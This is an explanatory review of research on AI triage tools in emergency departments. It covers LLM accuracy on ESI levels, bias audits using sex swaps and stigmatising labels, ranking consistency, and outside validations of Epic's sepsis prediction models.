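*Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (Zhang, Guo and Gong, 2026) used 2,083 visits from a public database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. On the visits reserved for testing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the recorded ESI level in 62.7% of cases, but it did not assign level 1 to any of the 33 patients recorded at that level, who needed a life-saving intervention immediately. It put 30 of them in level 2 and three in level 3, which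 is a much more dangerous error. Mistral-7B, a far smaller open-source model that the researchers had trained further on cases from the same database, correctly assigned level 1 to 8 of the 33.

The same study reports a more lenient measure that also accepts an answer one level too urgent, except that the model must identify level 1 exactly. Claude scored 82.5%, the best of any model. But 91% of the patients were at level 2 or 3, so a program that answered "2" every time would have scored about 91%.

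### Adding guidelines, past cases and training

The German results with a structured prompt suggest that LLMs do better when they have to follow the triage rules. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, used DeepSeek-V3 to build a system that looks up the rules before it answers. It first summarises the nurse's note and picks up to two relevant sections of Hong Kong's triage guidelines. It then searches 3,000 earlier visits to the same hospital for similar patients. Finally, the model weighs the guidelines, the earlier cases and the patient's own risk, and chooses one of five categories. The process takes about a minute per patient.

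The researchers tested it on 236 visits that senior nurses had recategorised. Retrieval raised exact agreement from 54.2% to 80.2% and weighted kappa from 0.801 to 0.902. The two senior nurses' kappa with each other was 0.887, so the system with retrieval agreed with their final verdict about as well as they agreed with each other.

Differences between the studies may explain why the plain model reached a kappa of 0.801 when a closely related model reached only 0.467 in Thessaloniki. The Hong Kong sample deliberately included extra patients from the rare categories, and almost 20% were in the top two. A wider spread of urgency increases the disagreement expected by chance, which raises kappa even if the model's errors are the same size. The senior nurses also judged from the same written notes as the model, whereas the Greek physicians had seen their patients. The 0.902 would probably be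 lower with the hospital's usual mix of patients.

When the researchers grouped the categories into immediate, urgent and non-urgent, retrieval cut over-triage from 68 patients to 30. Under-triage barely changed, from four patients to three, but it affected different patients. The plain model classified all 46 immediate patients correctly but put four urgent ones in the non-urgent queue, where patients typically wait about 240 minutes instead of 32. The retrieval system put no urgent patients in that queue but downgraded three immediate patients to urgent, and it isn't obvious which set of errors is safer.

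Lansiaux (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, trained models on recorded conversations between nurses and patients in Lille. In the best one, a French language model converted the transcript into numbers, and a classifier combined these with vital signs to choose a triage level. The paper reports that this model matched a panel of senior physicians in 90.0% of cases. But the paper also reports perfect accuracy on the 526 cases used for training and only about 50% on the 131 held back, so the model had largely memorised its training cases.

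The two results are consistent if the 90% covers all 657 patients, because 526 correct plus half of the other 131 is 591.5, or 90.0% of 657. The results are described as validation results, but the model's sensitivity for the two most urgent levels is calculated from all 90 such patients in the dataset. The 50% is therefore the better estimate of how the model would perform on new patients.

The comparison with nurses is no more reliable. According to the paper, nurses matched the panel in 30.3% of cases and came within one level in 49.8%. These figures imply a larger disagreement for about 330 patients, but the paper elsewhere reports only 47. The sample is also unusual because fewer than ten volunteer nurses made the recordings, which cover 0.9% of the department's visits and include only four patients at the most urgent level. Lansiaux acknowledges the memorisation, the selection and the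 shortage of critical patients, and advises against clinical use without much more testing.

### What counts as the correct level

All of these scores depend on whose judgement counts as correct. In Thessaloniki, the German study and the Boston database, the correct answer was the level a clinician chose during the visit. This needs no extra labelling because every record already contains a level, but it gives a model a higher score for copying clinicians' mistakes.

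A model that was always right would have agreed with the Californian nurses whom Sax and colleagues studied in only about two-thirds of visits. If a nurse gives the woman with the torn aorta a triage score of 3 and a model correctly gives her a 2, a study that treats the nurse's score as the standard will record over-triage by the model.

Some of the over-triage in Thessaloniki may be of this kind, but most of it probably isn't if Greek physicians err as Californian nurses do. Those nurses overestimated urgency almost nine times as often as they underestimated it, so a model that chooses even more urgent levels would mostly add to the existing over-triage. Finding out would require examining the disagreements, because an agreement score doesn't show which side was right.

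In the Hong Kong and Lille studies, experienced clinicians judged each case again without knowing the original level or the outcome. This removes mistakes a nurse made because she was rushed, but not those common in her profession. Experts also disagree with each other. The three physicians in Lille initially differed on 23.6% of cases, even though they had the full transcript and no queue. Experts working from the notes can't see that a patient is grey and sweating, so a panel may confidently agree on a level that the nurse who saw the patient had good reason to reject.

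Later outcomes, such as admission to intensive care, depend partly on treatment, even though they seem more objective. Good treatment makes a dangerous illness look mild. Suppose a model correctly flags 100 patients with early sepsis, and prompt antibiotics keep 60 of them out of intensive care. A standard that counts only intensive care and death would record those 60 as false alarms.

Counting treatment as a sign of severity creates the opposite problem. Wong and Wong followed 226 of their patients and classed 13 as having a life-threatening course. Their middle tier held another 117 who were admitted or needed substantial treatment, such as intravenous drugs or fluids. Staff decide whether to give a drip or admit a patient partly based on how urgent the patient seemed at triage, so a nurse who overestimates urgency can prompt treatment that later makes the rating look correct. This tends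 to favour the original nurses over any model that disagrees with them.

Of the 130 patients in the two more severe tiers, the retrieval system placed 124 (95.4%) in the top three categories, while the nurses had placed 117 (90.0%) there. The system and the nurses were about equally good at keeping the remaining patients in the lower categories. The comparison is probably biased in the nurses' favour, so this result is better evidence for the system than agreement with a panel, but it comes from one hospital and the difference was seven patients.

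Whether the system was wrong to downgrade the three immediate patients depends on the standard used to judge it. The expert panel considered all three under-triaged, but none was among the 13 patients whose illness became life-threatening. The experts may have been too cautious, or these patients may have done well because a nurse had them seen quickly, and we can't tell which from the records.

Even with agreed outcomes, someone has to decide how bad each error is. Wong and Wong built a harm score that gave 2 points for sending a middle-tier patient to the non-urgent queue and 1 point for over-triaging a mild case. (A life-threatening case in that queue would have cost 5 points, but there were none.) The nurses made 13 and 18 of these errors, the plain model 8 and 30, and the retrieval system 6 and 19:

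- nurses: 13 × 2 + 18 = 44
- plain model: 8 × 2 + 30 = 46
- retrieval system: 6 × 2 + 19 = 31

If the first kind of error counted for 3 points instead of 2, the nurses would have 57 points and the plain model 54, so the model would look safer. The retrieval system does best with either weighting, but its advantage over the nurses on this score could be due to chance.

### Better diagnosis with poor triage

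*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, reports a much more favourable result than these middling ones. The team tested a preview version of OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, partly on actual emergency cases from Beth Israel Deaconess. They graded the accuracy of its diagnoses at three moments between triage and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). The model matched and often outperformed physicians using only written documentation, as Smithsonian Magazine notes.

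Differences between hospitals or models are unlikely to explain the contrast with the triage studies, because Zhang and colleagues' results come from the same Boston hospital and show the same split within a single model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 included a correct diagnosis among its three suggestions in 84% of cases but recognised none of the 33 level-1 patients.

Much of the gap comes from the difference between diagnosis and triage. A diagnosis names the disease, while a triage level depends on how sick the patient is now and how much work the visit will take. Pneumonia may be level 1 in a patient who needs a breathing tube and level 3 in one who is comfortable and needs an X-ray and blood tests. "Pneumonia" would be the correct diagnosis for both patients, but it doesn't show which one to see first. A diagnosis of aortic dissection, however, nearly determines how urgent the case is, so an accurate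 diagnosis at triage could be valuable if someone acts on it.

Differences in scoring widen the gap between diagnosis and triage accuracy. Zhang and colleagues allowed the model three diagnoses, had another LLM judge them, and accepted a suggestion that fell within a broader category of the true diagnosis. For triage, the model had one attempt. Three guesses of 1, 2 and 3 would have included the correct level for 99% of the patients in the study. The reference answers also differ in quality, because a discharge diagnosis is made after days of tests and a triage level after a few minutes with the patient.

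The text also suits diagnosis better. Zhang and colleagues took each patient's history from the discharge note, which doctors complete after the hospital stay. Such a history may emphasise the details that turned out to matter and contain little about how ill the patient looked on arrival, which level 1 depends on. The researchers also excluded patients who had died, so the data lack some of the sickest people.

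In eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Brodeur said that a model could name the correct diagnosis and still recommend unnecessary tests that might harm the patient. His team presents the results as a reason to run clinical trials, which would measure what happens to patients when doctors use the model.

### Repeated answers and stated confidence

Asking a model the same question again, or asking how sure it is, may not help much when a nurse doubts its answer. When Benning and colleagues repeated their test, the answers varied substantially in 23% of cases, so the inconsistency seen with vignettes also occurs with real records.

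Average scores can hide changes in individual patients' levels from one run to the next. Wong and Wong ran their system five times with its randomness setting at zero, and its weighted kappa barely changed. That is reassuring about the system as a whole, but the score could also stay the same if one patient moved up a level while another moved down.

Benning and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were and calculated the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The errors ranged from 0.099 to 0.355, and most models were systematically overconfident. A model at the high end of that range might claim 90% confidence on average and be right about 55% of the time. The chatbots in the psychiatric vignette test were also highly confident in every emergency they missed. A hospital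 could rescale the stated percentages using its own past cases, but it would need to check whether wrong answers actually come with lower stated confidence.

Triage requires ranking patients because a free doctor can see only one of the people waiting. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) examined whether LLMs can produce a coherent ranking. They gave three small open-source models pairs of patients from the Boston database, asked who should go first, and combined the answers into a ranking of 500 patients. A model's answers are contradictory if they put A before B, B before C, and C before A. No ranking can satisfy all three answers, so at least one patient's place depends on how the software resolves the contradiction.

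The researchers measured this with a coefficient of consistency:

ζ = 1 − T / T_max

Here T is the number of circular triples and T_max is the largest number possible. The three models scored 0.82, 0.84 and 0.90. In a large group, T_max is about a quarter of all triples, so the share that is circular is roughly (1 − ζ)/4, or between 2.5% and 4.5%, compared with 25% for random answers. A ranking of 500 patients contains about 20.7 million triples, so even the most consistent model's answers would contain about 500,000 circular ones. The share stayed about the same whatever the number of patients, so a hospital could estimate it from a sample of 30 before using a model.

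Two complete runs of the same model put about 5% of patient pairs in opposite orders, partly because each run compared a different random 40% of the pairs. Agreement between runs was lower for smaller groups, and most waiting rooms hold fewer than 500 people.

ζ measures consistency, not accuracy, so a model that always put the healthiest patient first would have a perfect ζ of 1. The commercial models in the other studies are also much larger than these and may be more consistent. Some answers named one patient as the priority but gave a written justification for choosing the other, which would worry a nurse whatever the scores. The researchers used a second LLM to determine which patient these answers prioritized.

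## Changing one detail in the record

An agreement score doesn't show which facts in a record affected a model's answer. A model may match the urgency level the physician assigned because of the patient's blood pressure, or partly because she is a woman. Researchers test for this with counterfactuals. They give the model the same record twice, changing only one detail that should not affect urgency, and compare the answers. Each patient serves as her own control, so differences between the men and women who come to a hospital can't explain the result.

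The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the answer changes:

flip rate = pairs with different answers / all pairs

### How much of a flip rate is noise

Suppose researchers change the patient's sex in 100 records and the model assigns a different triage level in 12 of them, a flip rate of 12%. When they submit the same 100 records twice unchanged, 8 answers differ, so the noise floor is 8%. The change of sex accounts for roughly four percentage points, but the evidence for this is weak because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +12 points. With 1,000 records and the same rates, the interval would be about 1 to 7 points.

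The direction of the flips also helps, since random flips should go each way about equally often. If the woman got the less urgent level in 80 of 120 flips and the man in 40, the imbalance would suggest a real effect of sex, even if random flips were common.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) applied the test to 9,346 pairs of cases built from emergency records at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Each case contained the patient's age, sex, complaint, vital signs and medications, plus an invented first name. The second version of each case changed the patient's sex and used a first name to match. Five models assigned an ESI level to both versions, and their flip rates ranged from 9.9% to 43.8%. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any rate above 5% as more than random variation.

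The researchers measured the noise floor directly only for Gemini 3 Flash, which gave different answers to 2 of 499 repeated cases (0.4%), although through a different server from the one in the main test. For the other models, a rough estimate comes from another part of the study, where the researchers removed name, sex and age from both versions to see whether this would reduce bias. The two versions should then be identical, so any remaining flips are probably noise.

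| Model | Flip rate, sex and name swapped | Flip rate, name, sex and age removed | Surplus of flips against one sex, as a share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.7%, against women |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 4.4%, against women |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.5%, against women (could be chance) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.5%, against men (could be chance) |
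| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 1.8%, against men |

The last column combines each model's flip rate with its ratio of flips against women to flips against men. For DeepSeek, the ratio was 2.15 to 1, so about 765 flips left the woman with the less urgent level and 356 left the man with it. DeepSeek's flip rate is no higher than its apparent noise, but it has the clearest bias of the five. Nemotron has by far the highest flip rate, and most of it seems to have nothing to do with sex. A model that gives a different level to the same text more than half the time has a worse problem than bias. (The noise may differ between the shorter and longer prompts, so subtracting one column from the other would be too precise.)

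DeepSeek's bias was strongest for chest pain, where 91 flips went against the woman and 10 against the man. It was also stronger in patients aged 45 to 64 than in younger or older patients. A 63-year-old woman with a torn aorta would belong to both groups if the nurse recorded her complaint as chest pain.

Comparing outcomes for men and women would have missed this, because among patients whom DeepSeek placed at the same level, the hospital's admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

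In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025), researchers in Bordeaux used sex swaps to study staff rather than models. They trained a language model to reproduce the levels that staff had assigned, then swapped the patient's sex and looked for changes, treating the model's bias as evidence of human bias. According to Young and Matthews, the Bordeaux team found that the same case received a less urgent level about 2.1% more often when the patient was a woman. Young and Matthews call their own effect substantially larger, but they are comparing that percentage with ratios such as 2.15 to 1. If the 2.1% is a difference in percentage points, their corresponding figures are 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.7 for Gemini, which are not far from it.

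### Labels that push sicker patients back

When changing one detail flips a model's answer, the flip doesn't show which answer was right. In a study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas addressed this by using patients whose later course they knew. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) reports that the researchers paired patients at Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess who had seemed about equally ill on arrival. They asked three open-source models which patient was more likely to deteriorate and who should have priority. With neutral records, all three models picked the higher-risk patient at rates well above chance.

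The researchers then added one detail to the record of the patient who had later deteriorated. They counted a reversal as harmful if the model's choice moved away from that patient. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor caused harmful reversals in every model and both hospitals' records, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harm. Both percentages are the worst results, and the models differed a lot.

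Random flips could also produce some of these reversals. They are less of a problem for the comparison between wordings, because noise should affect both versions about equally. Alexander reports that the stigmatising version did more harm than the neutral one every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

The examples that UT Southwestern gives change both the tone and the facts. "Established patient with multiple chronic conditions" became "17 visits in the past 12 months", and "Opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" became "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Someone who injected heroin that day is at greater risk of an overdose or a serious infection, so a model that lowers that patient's priority makes a medical error as well as repeating a prejudice. The experiment shows that such details can do harm, but it doesn't isolate the effect of disrespectful language.

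The frequent-visitor label may also carry useful information. If frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients with the same vital signs, a model that lowered their priority slightly would be right more often than wrong across all patients. This test would record only the model's errors, because the researchers attached the label to patients who deteriorated.

That defence has limits in an emergency department. If the woman with the torn aorta has come in five times this year with back pain from strained muscles, her history makes another strain more likely, but it also makes the dissection easier to miss. A model that relies on the history may be right on average and still miss the patient who most needs urgent care.

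These labels can persist for years. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* describes how staff copy terms such as "non-compliant" and "poor historian" from one note to the next, where other care teams read them. If a triage model also reads old notes, a remark from one difficult visit could affect how the patient is triaged at later ones.

### Any added phrase can change the answer

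*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) also tested frequent visits and psychiatric history, but with quite different results. Ten open-source models each assigned an ESI level to 352 records from a children's emergency department, then to versions of those records with one extra line, such as "Requires interpreter at triage". The prompt listed details like these and included an instruction to ignore them.

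The researchers first ran every model five times on the unchanged records. Seven models gave the same answers each time. A small medical model, MedGemma-4B-PT, gave the same level in all five runs for only 3.7% of patients, so the researchers dropped it from the rest of the study.

A flip rate is not easy to interpret, even when the noise floor is zero. The table shows how often the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B, whose repeated answers never varied, changed the level it assigned after the researchers added a line.

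| Added line | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| No emergency visits in the past six months | 19.6% | 3.1% |
| Several visits for similar complaints | 19.3% | 6.0% |
| No psychiatric history | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| Psychiatric diagnosis and past hospital stay | 1.7% | 14.2% |

The model lowered the urgency just as often when the added line described a child with no recent visits as when it described frequent visits (fourth row). The presence of an extra line seems to have caused most of the response, so the fourth row alone does not show that the model penalises frequent visitors. A counterfactual test therefore needs two controls: an identical repeat and a harmless edit of about the same length.

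After allowing for this, a psychiatric history led Qwen to rate cases as more urgent, whereas in Jarrett's experiment it lowered some patients' priority. Either effect could do harm, the first through over-triage and the second through under-triage.

A version of Qwen that the researchers had trained further on triage cases changed its answer in 5.3% of tests, compared with 16.0% for the original. Size and medical training did not reliably help. GPT-OSS-120B changed its answer in 40.8% of tests and the medical model MedGemma-27B-IT in 41.2%. A busy department does not make a child less ill, but even the retrained Qwen lowered the urgency for 10.5% of children when told that they had arrived during a busy night or weekend, compared with 6.5% for a weekday.

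Some of the changes may be correct. The original Qwen raised the urgency for 33% of children when the line mentioned concerns about safety at home. The prompt included an instruction to disregard that detail, but a nurse might well have raised the urgency too. Aljohani and colleagues therefore leave such details out of their main measure of bias and argue that clinicians should review them.

### Why the audits disagree

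A much larger audit by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine*, did find effects of income and other social details. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases with 32 patient backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models more often recommended CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and no further tests for low-income ones. Some also recommended mental health evaluations based on the patient's background rather than medical need.

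These results are compatible with Jarrett's finding of no consistent harm from race or insurance. A model can recommend fewer scans for a poor patient without moving her back in the queue. Omar and colleagues compared recommendations for patients with the same clinical details, so they could show unequal treatment without knowing which treatment was better. If a scan wasn't needed, the rich patient received the worse advice. Jarrett's measure can miss unequal treatment, because changes that cancel out or differ between models would not appear as consistent harm.

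The task affects the numbers too. On a five-level scale, a changed detail with a small effect alters the answer only if the patient is near a boundary between levels. Jarrett's models had to choose between two patients who had seemed about equally ill, so a small effect could determine the choice. His 9.4% would probably be lower for two patients picked at random from a waiting room. The harder test is still relevant because nurses would most want a second opinion when patients are similar.

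Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, changed race and sex together. They made 12 versions of each of 190 patients, covering two sexes and six racial categories, and tested seven models on the resulting 2,280 cases. They found differences between the sexes that were larger in some racial groups than in others, a pattern that a test can miss if it changes only race or averages over everyone. But 190 patients are too few to reliably estimate how often rare but serious errors occur.

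Young and Matthews assumed that sex and race should never affect triage, though they acknowledged that sex can matter clinically. For example, abdominal pain in a woman of 30 may come from a pregnancy outside the womb, which can cause fatal bleeding, so it could be correct to give her a more urgent level than a man. They excluded 22 cases with plainly sex-linked complaints but kept ordinary abdominal pain. Their chest-pain result is harder to justify, because they cite decades of evidence that emergency staff already underestimate heart disease in women.

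Small changes to the prompt can alter the results as much as a change of model. When Young and Matthews told the models not to let demographics influence them, Gemini's ratio of flips against women fell from 1.34 to 1.10, but DeepSeek's barely changed. With the same instruction, the flip rates of Mistral and GPT-4.1 Nano roughly tripled or more, to 34.3% and 38.1%. They interpret these increases as greater sensitivity to gender, but did not measure the noise floor with that prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek's flip rate from 12.0% to 57.5% and made all five models agree less with staff.

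Removing the sensitive details is a more direct remedy, and in the same study it brought DeepSeek's ratio to exactly 1.00. That result is expected, because removing the details makes the two versions identical and the model has no way to favour one of them. The test also could not detect a response to indirect clues, such as a medication that mostly women take, because they would remain in both versions. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) examines this problem, and Young and Matthews cite it as evidence that such clues can trigger bias after the explicit identifiers are removed. Removing age also takes away information a nurse needs, which may partly explain why DeepSeek's weighted kappa fell from 0.535 to 0.446.

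### Missing vital signs and unfamiliar hospitals

A model should give the same answer when an irrelevant detail changes. It also has to work when a relevant detail, such as temperature, is missing, or when it was trained on patients from another hospital. To test these last two situations, Lee and colleagues trained on Boston records from 2014 to 2016 and tested on 1,000 Boston patients from 2017 to 2019, deliberately including incomplete records. In Korea, they trained on 689 patients from one hospital and tested on 580 from another.

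| Method | Weighted kappa, Boston, later years | Weighted kappa, second Korean hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.348 | 0.339 |
| XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees | 0.408 | 0.113 |
| BioBERT, a smaller language model | 0.572 | 0.427 |
| GPT-4o without examples | 0.562 | 0.599 |
| GPT-4o with 40 similar past cases | 0.654 | 0.667 |

The researchers conclude that LLMs are more robust than conventional models, and the Korean results support this. XGBoost did little better than chance there, and logistic regression under-triaged 42.5% of patients at the second Korean hospital, compared with 23.7% in Boston.

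The comparison favours the LLMs in two ways. Logistic regression and XGBoost received no text, so they lacked the patient's main complaint. They also had to learn triage from only 689 Korean patients, while GPT-4o had already learned from an enormous amount of text. BioBERT did receive the complaint, and it matched plain GPT-4o in Boston but performed much worse than GPT-4o in Korea. This result is better evidence of a real difference in robustness, though it comes from only two hospitals, both urban and academic.

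GPT-4o's kappa was 0.923 on cases from the official ESI handbook and 0.562 on the Boston records. The handbook cases contain full descriptions, so missing information probably explains part of the drop. But experts chose the handbook's answers carefully, while busy nurses assigned the Boston levels, and the handbook may have been in GPT-4o's training data. The gap is therefore an upper limit on how much sparse records reduce agreement.

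Missing values are also hard to simulate because staff don't leave them out at random. A nurse may skip a blood pressure reading because the patient looks well, or because a team has already rushed him to the resuscitation room. Deleting values at random would produce records unlike those of either kind of patient.

A counterfactual test can still show how a model handles a missing measurement. For example, a tester can delete a dangerously low oxygen saturation of 84% from a complete record. A model can't be expected to give the same answer without that number. The safe response is to ask for the measurement, but the model can't do so if the prompt accepts only a number from 1 to 5. The record then goes into the queue with a level based on the normal values that remain.

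### Errors that no swap reveals

Counterfactual tests don't measure whether a model's answers are correct. A program that always answers "3" would pass every one, with a flip rate of zero, no noise and no bias, even if "3" were wrong for every patient.

Something close to this happened when Young and Matthews asked Gemini to reason step by step. It assigned level 1 to 93% of cases. Its ratio of flips against women to flips against men was 1.00, a perfect score, but its weighted kappa was 0.006, no better than chance.

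Gemini's ordinary answers had the opposite fault. Staff had put 16.8% of the patients in the sample at level 1, but Gemini put only 1.6% there and moved 78% of the level-1 patients to level 2. All five models made this kind of error. Comparing patients in pairs doesn't reveal it, because a man and a woman who both need a breathing tube count as consistent if the model gives both a 2. Jarrett's count of reversals also misses it, because the error was there before the researchers added a detail.

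Changing a detail that should matter tests for the reverse problem, in which a model fails to respond to relevant information. The paired shoulder and elbow vignettes were a test of this kind. Unchanged advice was an error there, though it would have been a success if the detail changed had been the patient's sex or race. For the woman with the torn aorta, the more useful test is to add the words "sudden" and "tearing" to her record and see whether her triage level changes.

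## Outside checks of risk scores, ECG readers and scan readers

Lee and colleagues found that a classifier trained at one Korean hospital did little better than chance at another. Hospitals need to know about such failures before they buy a classifier, and the developer's figures may not show them. An external validation tests the model again on patients from elsewhere, and is preferably run by researchers who had no part in building it.

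The best-documented example concerns sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs and can kill within hours or days. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals installed. The model adds up weighted facts from each patient's record to produce a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 to 20 minutes. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital has chosen.

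### The first large outside test

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

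At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays. Of these, 843 involved sepsis, so about seven in eight alerts were false. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of the total.

The alert might have helped only 183 of the 843 patients, because the rest received antibiotics promptly anyway. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients (6,971 / 183) to find one such patient.

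Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between the two AUCs to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened. A model developed this way learns to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians will recognise and when. Singh said this definition matters less to patients, but did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

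### Inputs that reveal what clinicians already suspect

Antibiotic orders are among the original model's inputs, so when a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score rises and can trigger an alert. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis an hour later, a validation study counts the alert as a correct early warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain information about the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

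Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They scored the model three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions. They took an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. Lactate builds up when tissues lack oxygen.

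| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before clinicians acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

For a doctor who wants a warning, the relevant result is in the last row, where the model did no better than chance. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had acted before the patient met the criteria, so the usual scoring method for such models, used in the second row, counts many alerts as successes even though they came too late to be useful.

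Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without treatments or test orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of Epic's drop may therefore reflect the difficulty of predicting sepsis earlier, from less data. The method may also have slightly understated performance because it used each patient's highest score. A patient without sepsis who stayed for several days had more chances to get a high score than a septic patient whose treatment began within hours.

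Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and found that it improved patients' outcomes. That is possible even with a poor AUC, since an alert can speed up a treatment by reminding a doctor who is already considering it.

The original model did no better in emergency departments. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits to two county departments in Houston. Half of the alerts for septic patients came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The paper puts sensitivity within a six-hour window at 14.7%, but that calculation leaves out septic patients whose alerts came at other times. Measured against all 5,433 sepsis cases, the 550 timely alerts amount to 10%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 1,126 for what seems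 to be the same group, which would make it 21%.)

### When the patients change

A model can also fail because its patients no longer resemble those in its development data, a problem known as dataset shift. The COVID-19 pandemic suddenly caused such a shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the number of sepsis alerts before and after the pandemic began. Alerts rose sharply even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

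Sepsis alerts increased even though the formula stayed the same. COVID-19 brought in patients with fever, fast breathing and low oxygen, which also occur in sepsis, while cancelled operations kept many healthier patients away. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because severe COVID-19 can cause sepsis.

Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have seen little wrong, because the pandemic had raised many scores together without changing their order much. A daily count of alerts would have revealed the change.

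### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, uses the Sepsis-3 clinical definition instead of billing codes, and lets each hospital retrain the model on its own patients. By August 2025, organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

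*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems, all of which had retrained the model. To compare the systems, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% | Positive predictive value | Share caught if excluded cases count as missed |
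|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 51% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 54% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 48% |

The last column corrects for patients the researchers left out. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't back yet, so patients who became septic in that hour before the result came in had no usable score. They made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. These patients matter a great deal in an emergency department, since many were probably already very ill on arrival.

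The thresholds differ so much that a hospital can't safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and perhaps far fewer. Retraining at each site may explain part of the difference, because the same score can mean different risks in two retrained models. The patients also differed, and the model did better where a larger share of sepsis cases began before or soon after arrival. It did worse in the two systems that were each a single specialist referral centre.

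The revised model clearly outperformed the original, which had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians acted. However, staff could see the alerts, which is a reason for caution. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as septic only if someone orders cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can make the patient more likely to be counted as septic. Sepsis rates did not rise after the revised model was introduced, which is somewhat reassuring, but the original had already been sending alerts.

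In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by running the model silently on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. The same scores gave an AUC of 0.89 with Sepsis-3, 0.94 with the definition that Medicare uses to grade hospitals, and 0.85 with the one that public health officials use to count cases.

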